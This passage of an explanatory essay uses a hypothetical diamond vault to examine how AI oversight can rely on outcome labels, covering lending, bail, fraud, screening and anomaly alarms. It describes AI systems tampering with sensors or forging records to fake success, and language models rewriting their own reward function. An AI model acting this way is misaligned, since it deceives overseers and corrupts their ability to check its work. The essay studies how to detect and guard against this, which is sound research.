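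The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Adding the interval cancers gives 420 and 355. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but the AI group had 65 more. Some of the difference may be chance, and some may be cancers that the standard group's later screenings will find. Some may also be *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, says a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But detecting harmless cancers would have raised the measured sensitivity just as much as detecting dangerous ones.

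Because the trial was randomized, it could compare the two reading methods without anyone having to explain individual cancers. Relabeling an individual mammogram is harder. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists review the screening mammograms of 429 women who later had an interval cancer. In 61% the cancer wasn't visible. Another 26% showed signs so subtle that missing them didn't count as a mistake, and in 13% the original readers had missed or misinterpreted the cancer.

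A team that relabeled all 429 images as "shows a cancer" would therefore be wrong about six in ten of them. The concept "this woman has cancer" is no easier to label, since some of the invisible tumors may already have been there and others may have grown later. Radiologists sorted the images by judgment, knowing that every woman in the set had developed cancer. Lång and her co-authors note that such a review tends to find more missed cancers than a blind one. So the outcome showed that something had gone undetected, but people still had to judge what it implied about the image.

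### Refused loans and detained defendants

If the operators hold back a flagged plan, they never learn whether the diamond would have survived it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. The outcomes on record depend on what people decided, so a lender that refuses a flagged loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls running into this as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but there was no record when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

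Suppose the AI would approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. Strict loan officers approved 400 of those 600, and 390 of them repaid. The other 200 never got a loan. The default rate among the AI's choices could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all 200 would have repaid, to 35%, if none would have.

Officers who approve more applicants can narrow this range, because they reveal outcomes that stricter colleagues would have hidden. Lakkaraju and her co-authors use this difference between decision-makers, and D'Amour explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that combines outcomes from both groups. Suppose the company assigns applicants to officers at random, and the lenient officers approve 450 of an equivalent 600, of whom 375 repay and 75 default. Then at least 390 of the AI's 600 would repay and at least 75 would default, so the AI's default rate must lie between 12.5% and 35%. This range is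 still wide, and without new assumptions the company could narrow it only by lending to more of the remaining 135 people.

Sometimes the decision itself produces the recorded outcome. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail failed to appear in court, because the authorities brought the rest there from jail. A model trained on these labels without correction would learn that the defendants judges trusted least were the most likely to appear.

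Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling the cases of detained defendants. One keeps the recorded labels, which assumes that these defendants would have come to court. Another relabels them all as failures to appear, which assumes that the judges were always right. A third leaves these cases out, and a fourth does the same but gives more weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. The fifth copies the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. Nobody can verify the assumptions behind any of these methods, yet the choice of method sometimes affected the models' predictions more than the type of model did.

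If a vault locked down whenever its alarm fired, the record would be equally misleading, because the diamond would be safe after every flagged plan. Operators who labeled those plans "safe" would train the mapping to classify thefts as safe.

Lenders can avoid the problem by approving a few applicants they would normally refuse. This costs money, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) looks for decision rules that account for the lender's losses while it learns. Lenders can tolerate a bad loan, but the operators could let a random share of suspected thefts go ahead only if they first replaced the diamond with a piece of glass.

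### Fraud labels that arrive too late

Banks often learn that a payment was fraudulent only when a customer disputes it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a delay of 30 to 180 days after the decision, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports months to years for insurance claims. By the time a bank gets the label, criminals may have changed their methods. The label is still correct for the old payment, but the same features may mean something different in today's payments. A mapping just corrected on old fraud can therefore be wrong about new fraud, which the bank most needs to detect.

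Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, express this as a ratio,

$$\rho=\frac{\Delta}{W},$$

where $\Delta$ is the delay before a label arrives and $W$ is the time it takes for the old pattern to give way to the new one. They call a ratio of 0.25 safe and a ratio of 2 unsafe, because by then the pattern has changed completely before the label arrives. If fraud patterns turn over in 60 days and labels take 90, the ratio is 1.5.

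In Awad and Sengar's simulated data, classifiers made worse predictions about new cases as the ratio rose. But accuracy didn't clearly differ between gradual and sudden changes in the pattern, even though a sudden change makes the ratio enormous. The simulations therefore don't show that the ratio matters more than the length of the delay. Awad and Sengar also had the classifiers predict again for cases still awaiting labels whenever labels for older cases arrived and updated the model. This recovered most of the lost accuracy in the simulations. On real data, it helped where patterns were changing and did nothing where they were stable. A better prediction two months later can't stop a payment, but it could help a bank decide which stored cases to investigate first.

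Old labels can't guarantee that a mapping works today, however many there are. Deng (2026) proves this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* by comparing two possible worlds with the same past labels and the same payments today. In one, none of the payments the system is about to approve are fraudulent, and in the other, all of them are. The bank can't tell from what it has observed which world it is in, so it has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

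Deng makes that limit explicit. If $r$ is the highest error rate that past audits leave plausible, $\bar a$ is the average age of their labels and $\lambda$ is the fastest increase the bank considers possible, today's error rate is at most

$$r+\lambda\,\bar a .$$

Suppose the audits support a fraud rate of at most 0.4%, and their labels are 90 days old on average. If fraud can rise by 0.005 percentage points a day, the limit is 0.85%, and a bank that tolerates 1% can approve these payments automatically. If fraud can rise twice as fast, the limit is 1.3%, and people have to keep reviewing them. The bank has to choose $\lambda$ from policy or experience before it sees the audit results.

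The audits must also cover a random selection of payments. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that a delay unrelated to both the model's decision and the true answer only makes an estimate out of date. If either one affects which labels arrive, the estimate is also biased. Random audits prevent this bias but take up analysts' time. In Deng's simulations on three financial datasets, too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually gave analysts more work than they saved.

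### A win after move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have considered playing, and some expert commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and move 37 became famous as a brilliant move.

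The win is some evidence for the move, because a serious blunder would probably have lost the game against Lee. But AlphaGo won four of the five games, so it might well have won this one with an ordinary move too. Suppose its chance of winning was 80% after move 37 and would have been 75% after the move that experts preferred. The win is then only 1.07 times as likely as it would be if both moves gave a 75% chance, so it barely changes the odds that move 37 was the better choice.

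Researchers could test this by having AlphaGo play from the same position many times, choosing between the two moves at random. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points in win rate would take about 1,100 games with each move. Even then, the result would apply to AlphaGo, which can follow up well on such a move, and might not apply to a human player.

Labeling every move in a won game a "good move" would be a poor choice, because the winner also makes mistakes. The label "won" is beyond dispute, since the rules of Go define winning. Nobody can make a lost position look like a win to a referee who counts correctly, but the vault has no such referee.

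### When the sensors show a good outcome

In the vault, the outcome label for a plan comes from the same kind of sensors that the plan may have fooled. If an arm has put a convincing replica on the pedestal, the camera will still show a diamond next month. The outcome looks good even though the concept has failed, so the operators add a wrong "yes" to the training data, and it seems more objective than a guard's opinion.

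*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make it look as if it has achieved a good result when it hasn't. One dataset consists of short computer programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that contains a diamond. The three measurements taken afterwards are the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description of its contents includes the word "Diamond".

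In one of these programs, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains. The protector has already rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements come out positive even though the diamond is gone. Another dataset contains stories about an AI system that has to reach a profit target. In some of them, the system forges the bank's website and the transaction records so that an auditor will believe it succeeded.

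The training data for the diamond problem include 5,000 programs that are too simple to involve tampering and 20,000 that may involve it. The researchers built the 20,000 so that 40% have the diamond and three positive measurements, and 10% have three positive measurements but no diamond. Among those with three positive measurements, using the measurements as labels would be right for 80% of the programs and wrong for the 20% in which the deception succeeded. The researchers chose the 10% figure rather than estimating it from how often real systems tamper.

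The simple programs don't solve the problem, because "the diamond is there" and "all three measurements will be positive" fit them equally well, just as the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the easy scenes. Roger and his co-authors found techniques that did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets, though none reached the best possible performance. They hope to detect tampering by using the model's internal information about it. That is reasonable, but the operators would again have to interpret the model's internal states, which is what they wanted the outcome label to help with.

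The 2023 datasets contain examples of tampering that people or a language model wrote on request. In later experiments, models did the tampering themselves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time in new environments, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. According to the review, such a training sequence may never arise naturally.

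Tampering may do more lasting damage when an AI system improves its own software. According to *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), later versions can inherit altered parts of the system, so the effects can accumulate. Similarly, if a plan rewired the vault's camera, every outcome label the operators collected from it afterward would be suspect, including labels for plans unrelated to the theft.

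### Experiments, more sensors and proofs

Operators can look for evidence that would differ depending on whether the concept applies, and they can often do so before anything bad happens. In breast screening, this means taking another kind of picture now instead of waiting two years. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, an AI system selects women for an additional MRI scan after a clear mammogram. An earlier Dutch trial offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and halved the rate of interval cancers among those invited. Lång and her co-authors note that the additional scans lead to more false alarms and cost more money.

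An experiment can also answer a question without anyone having to wait for a bad outcome. The dog's owner could find out whether a mirrored animal can digest ordinary food by feeding it ordinary food and seeing whether it starves. A chemist could instead make the mirrored form of one digestive enzyme and test whether it breaks down ordinary protein in a dish. The main advantage of waiting is that it would reveal the problem even to people who didn't know what to look for, so it's worth recording outcomes even when experiments are possible.

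Extra sensors help if they respond to something the plan didn't manipulate. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes an error in a reading, which changes nothing else in the world, from a change in the thing itself, which can affect everything that depends on it. A real theft makes the building lighter and might bring a large diamond onto the market, even if the camera's picture stays the same. The operators should therefore measure consequences of the diamond's presence that are far removed from the camera. But the paper models faults as arising independently, while a plan that a search has selected for its good results might alter both the camera and the scale weighing the building.

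A formal proof doesn't depend on sensors. Engineers might prove from a mathematical model of the arm that no sequence of the 300 commands can bring its gripper within a meter of the pedestal. The proof would cover every starting position, and the operators would have it before running the plan. It would not account for a quirk of the electronics that the model omits, or for a second thief. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, people would also have to check that the formal version matches what they meant.

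None of these methods settles an open concept. Suppose the shareholders in Armstrong's story are delighted with their teddy bears a year later. Their delight doesn't settle whether the company's AI should have made the teddies. It also isn't independent of the plan, because the teddies manage their owners' social media accounts and may have changed what the owners want by then.

Waiting also fails when a single bad outcome is too many. Operators would have to run about 3,000 flagged plans without a loss to be 95% confident, from outcomes alone, that fewer than one such plan in 1,000 would lose the diamond. If the true rate is one in 1,000, they have a 95% chance of losing the diamond before they finish.

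## Abstaining on flagged inputs

Operators who can't afford to lose a single diamond can refuse to carry out flagged plans. *Abstention* means declining to give an answer or to act on one. Here the system abstains, not the labeler. Researchers call a model that answers some inputs and declines others a *selective predictor*, and they describe it with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers input $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $e(x)$ be 1 if its answer is or would be wrong. Then

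$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb E[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb E[g(x)\,e(x)]}{\mathbb E[g(x)]}.$$

In the earlier invented example, the alarm flagged 5,700 of 100,000 inputs. Suppose the mapping is wrong on 40% of these, on 10% of the 7,000 unflagged inputs that people can't judge, and on 0.3% of the other 87,300. If the mapping answers every input, its error rate is 3.2%. If it abstains on every flagged input, coverage falls to 94.3% and selective risk to 1.0%.

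Operators would have trouble measuring that 1.0%, though. About 700 of the 962 remaining errors are on inputs that people can't judge. If the labelers who check the system's answers are fooled on all of those, they will report a selective risk of about 0.3%.

### Silence, default actions and steering

Abstention can mean three things. The reporter can give no answer, which leaves the decision to somebody else. The vault can take a default action, such as holding the plan back and keeping the doors locked. Or the search procedure can discard plans with unclear outcomes and look for one whose outcome is clear.

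A planner can steer toward plain outcomes even if the concept doesn't cover every case, as one side argued in the debate about the mirrored dog. It needs only a reporter that can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" and that meets two conditions. The diamond must plainly be in the vault whenever the reporter answers "yes", and at least one plan that the operators could carry out must get a "yes". The reporter can answer "unclear" even in plain cases, so it doesn't have to locate the concept's exact boundary.

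Sometimes none of the available plans leads to a clear outcome. If a thief has already sawn the diamond in two and swallowed one half, none of them will leave a whole diamond in the vault, so the owners have to decide what would count as success. The reporter can also fail to detect an unclear case. A reporter that has never encountered molecular handedness might label the mirrored dog "healthy" without indicating any uncertainty.

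A search makes the chance of such a failure higher than the selective risk. Suppose the reporter answers "yes" for 1,000 candidate plans and is wrong about ten of them. Operators who picked one of the 1,000 at random would lose the diamond 1% of the time. But the vault's search picks the plan whose video has the highest predicted rating, so it will pick one of the ten if tampering produces better-looking videos than real protection does.

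In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong extends steering to open concepts by proposing a default penalty on situations in which the ideas people associate with a strong preference no longer occur together. One of his examples is a race of beings who want to be slaves. Once they exist, there may be no point in freeing them, but people can still prefer a world that uses non-conscious robots and never creates such beings. Under this rule, the AI in his teddy-bear story would have looked for a way to benefit the shareholders without using brain tissue.

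Armstrong accepts that the penalty favors the status quo and allows other considerations to override it. For example, older ideas about sexuality have broken down, and people may, on reflection, be content with the result. A commenter on the essay argued that the rule follows from an asymmetry between errors. A good planner brings about a situation it badly overrates, but if it underrates one, it only misses an opportunity.

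### What cautious agents assume about their helpers

Theories of cautious agents differ in what they expect a human helper to know. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, doesn't consult anyone about the new situation. The agent treats the reward its designers specified as evidence of what they wanted in the training environment, and it considers every reward function $R$ that fits this evidence. A very cautious version then chooses the plan with the best worst case,

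$$\max_{\text{plan}}\ \min_{R}\ R(\text{plan}).$$

Suppose the candidate concepts in the vault example are "the diamond is there" and "an observer would believe the diamond is there". A plan that swaps out the diamond scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so its worst-case score is 0. A plan that leaves the diamond alone scores 1 on both, so the agent prefers it. Nobody has to judge the flagged plan, so the method works just as well when nobody can. But the right concept has to be among the candidates, and some available plan has to score well on all of them.

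In the "knows what it knows" framework of Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), a learner must either answer accurately or admit that it doesn't know and learn from the reply. In the simplest case, the learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is right. It answers when all the remaining candidates agree and asks when they don't. Each correct reply eliminates at least one candidate, so a learner that starts with 256 candidates asks at most 255 questions and never makes a mistake.

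This guarantee depends on a helper who knows the answer. If she can't judge the input and guesses wrong, the learner discards the right rule and can then make mistakes without asking her. If she replies "I can't tell", the learner discards no rules and can keep abstaining on such inputs. It still makes no mistakes, but there is no longer a limit on how often it abstains.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent (2020) asks a mentor to act instead of asking her for a label. It does so only finitely many times, and eventually its actions are at least as good as the mentor's would be in the same situations. Its designers can also make it very unlikely to cause certain events, such as a big red button being pressed, unless the mentor has caused them before. A mentor who can't tell where a plan would leave the diamond can still decline it. The agent would then probably never be the first to open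 the ceiling hatch, but it loses this protection if she is fooled into opening the hatch once.

### How often the agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help such an agent needs. In each round $t$, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent's action in round $t$ avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds is then the product of the $\mu_t$. The agent never observes these probabilities. The aim is for the agent to approach the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe as $T$ grows, while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

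They prove this is impossible in general. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, and the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. Suppose there are 1,000 sections, and a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 2,000. An agent that guesses in almost all sections will be wrong in about half of them. Over 100,000 rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about four in a million, even though the mentor would never have caused one.

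The aim becomes achievable if two conditions hold. An ordinary algorithm must be able to learn the mentor's policy when mistakes are harmless, and her actions must carry over to similar inputs. If $\pi(x)$ is her action on input $x$, the second condition is

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. The agent learns a policy from her answers and follows it on familiar inputs. It asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier one on which she chose the action it is about to take. This test of distance is a kind of alarm.

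The second condition would fail in the vault if the agent measured distance between videos. Footage of a perfect replica has distance zero from footage of the diamond, but a plan that is safe in one case can be a theft in the other. The agent would need a distance based on what the predictor represents, so the theory assumes much of what ARC's alarm is supposed to provide.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. They also point out a weakness in earlier guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, which compare the agent with the mentor starting from the situation the agent has already reached. An agent that has lost the diamond can satisfy such a guarantee by doing as well as anyone could without it. The 2025 result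 compares the agent and the mentor from the same initial state, so the agent is also judged on the situations its own actions lead to.

The agent may still have to ask very often. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the bound on its questions over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million rounds is 100,000 questions if $n$ is 2 and about 530,000 if $n$ is 10. A useful description of the vault would need far more than ten numbers.

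All these guarantees are also relative to the mentor. Suppose she has a 0.1% chance of approving a disaster each time she decides on a flagged plan. Her chance of getting through 1,000 such plans safely is 37%, and an agent that matches her perfectly does no better. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe and suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists.

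But a safe mentor doesn't have to be a good judge. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent's long-run reward can approach the best possible even with a suboptimal mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. For flagged plans, this requires much less of a person than relabeling does, because she needs to know one safe thing to do and doesn't need to know where the diamond is.

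### Language models that may quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested abstention in 12 language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of the 144 simulated tasks involved a harmless request that left out something important. In one example, the user wants to send all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. When the instructions merely allowed the model to quit, it identified the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. When they required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, it stopped and prompted the user to specify the address.

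Across all the models, the requirement raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while permission alone raised it by 0.17. Helpfulness hardly changed, falling by 0.03 with the requirement. The researchers attribute the weak effect of permission to a "compulsion to act". The models differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B quit none.

These averages don't show whether the models quit the right tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 as its coverage fell to 28%, but that score includes the tasks it quit. Selective risk may be no lower than before, which would be the case if the tasks it quit averaged 2.7.

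Every task also contained a trap, so the test can't show how often the models would abandon ordinary work. The user could have resolved the Bitcoin problem by naming an address, but nobody the vault's operators could ask knows the answer.

### A clever defense that looks like a theft

An alarm on the vault may also stop the AI from protecting the diamond. ARC's proposal distinguishes three reasons why the diamond might appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, the AI stops a thief with a clever defense, or a thief tampers with the sensors. Christiano believed that the alarm could probably distinguish tampering from a defense. But if the training data contained no attempted robberies, the alarm might also flag a defense because it differs from a quiet night. Operators who hold back every flagged plan would then block the defense.

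Christiano saw no solution with only one sensor, so he proposed two, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night or after a successful defense, both readings look normal because the diamond is in place. When a thief tampers with the sensors, the readings look normal for some other reason. The alarm should therefore trace both readings back to the first cause they share.

As before, the alarm searches for the set of reasons that explains the new input worst. Each set must now explain why the camera and the plate *both* look normal in the trusted data, and must also explain each of the two readings separately on the new input. The score is the smallest share of the two readings' agreement on the new input that any such set explains.

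Suppose the AI has stopped a thief. To explain the camera's picture, a set of links must include the one from the defense to the diamond being safe. To explain the trusted data, it must also include the one from the diamond being safe to the sensors agreeing. Together these links explain why the sensors agree on the new input, so the alarm doesn't go off.

Suppose a thief has tampered with both sensors. A set can include one link from the tampering to the camera's reading and another to the plate's. It can leave out any link from the tampering to the agreement between the two readings, because the trusted data don't require one. The agreement then has no explanation, and the alarm fires.

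ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations, though the idea looked plausible for the simple kind of explanation ARC was then studying. The choice of sensors also matters. If both sensors sent their readings through the same computer, their nearest common cause would be that computer's signal rather than the diamond, so a thief who hacked the computer might escape detection.

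Christiano also thought that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very useful. It might follow a plan that no person understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. For example, it could arrange the building's patrols and lighting so well that no thief ever tries to break in.

### When holding a plan back is dangerous

How safe a default action is depends on the situation. Let $p$ be the chance that running a flagged plan loses the diamond and $d$ the chance that holding it back does. Operators who care only about the diamond should hold the plan back when $d<p$. Suppose $p$ is 20%. On a quiet night, $d$ might be 0.1%, and the operators should clearly hold the plan back. If a thief is already reaching for the pedestal, $d$ might be 90%, and they should run the plan even though the alarm has fired. The alarm doesn't estimate either probability, and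 on an input that people can't judge, their estimate of $p$ may be little more than a guess.

Stopping is usually a safe default for a car, but it added to the congestion when many Waymo cars stopped at the same time during the San Francisco power outage. Engineers can sometimes prepare a better default in advance. For example, a steel box that closes over the pedestal without the AI's help would lower $d$ every night a plan has to wait.

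Caution can also lose customers. Suppose two companies each face 100 break-ins, and in each one the AI's best plan sets off the alarm. Eighty of the plans would stop the thief, and 20 would let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing replica. One company runs all the plans and keeps 80 diamonds. The other runs none of them, relies on its steel boxes and keeps 90. The first company's cameras show 100 diamonds and the second's show 90, so the first company looks better until an owner has a stone examined.

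The same thing can happen inside a single company. Somebody notices when a false alarm blocks a good plan, but a disguised theft that gets past a looser alarm can go unnoticed because the camera still shows a diamond. Managers who adjust the threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it. They could instead choose the threshold using staged thefts and commit to it before they know how many plans it will block.

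### Abstention is not a repair

If the diamond is either in the vault or gone, "unclear" isn't the correct answer, so a system that abstains avoids an error without fixing the mapping. Open concepts are an exception. If people haven't decided whether diamond dust on the pedestal counts as the diamond, "unclear" is the best answer available, and a mapping that learns to give it has improved.

Abstention can support a later repair, because it adds no wrong labels to the training data and gives the operators time to test the plan on a piece of glass or install a scale. It can also delay repair, because plans that never run produce no outcome labels. The agents in Plaut and colleagues' theory need less help over time because the mentor's actions teach them what to do. But if the vault's mentor can only decline, her agent will learn to decline such plans by itself, and the mapping will not get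 better at predicting where they leave the diamond.
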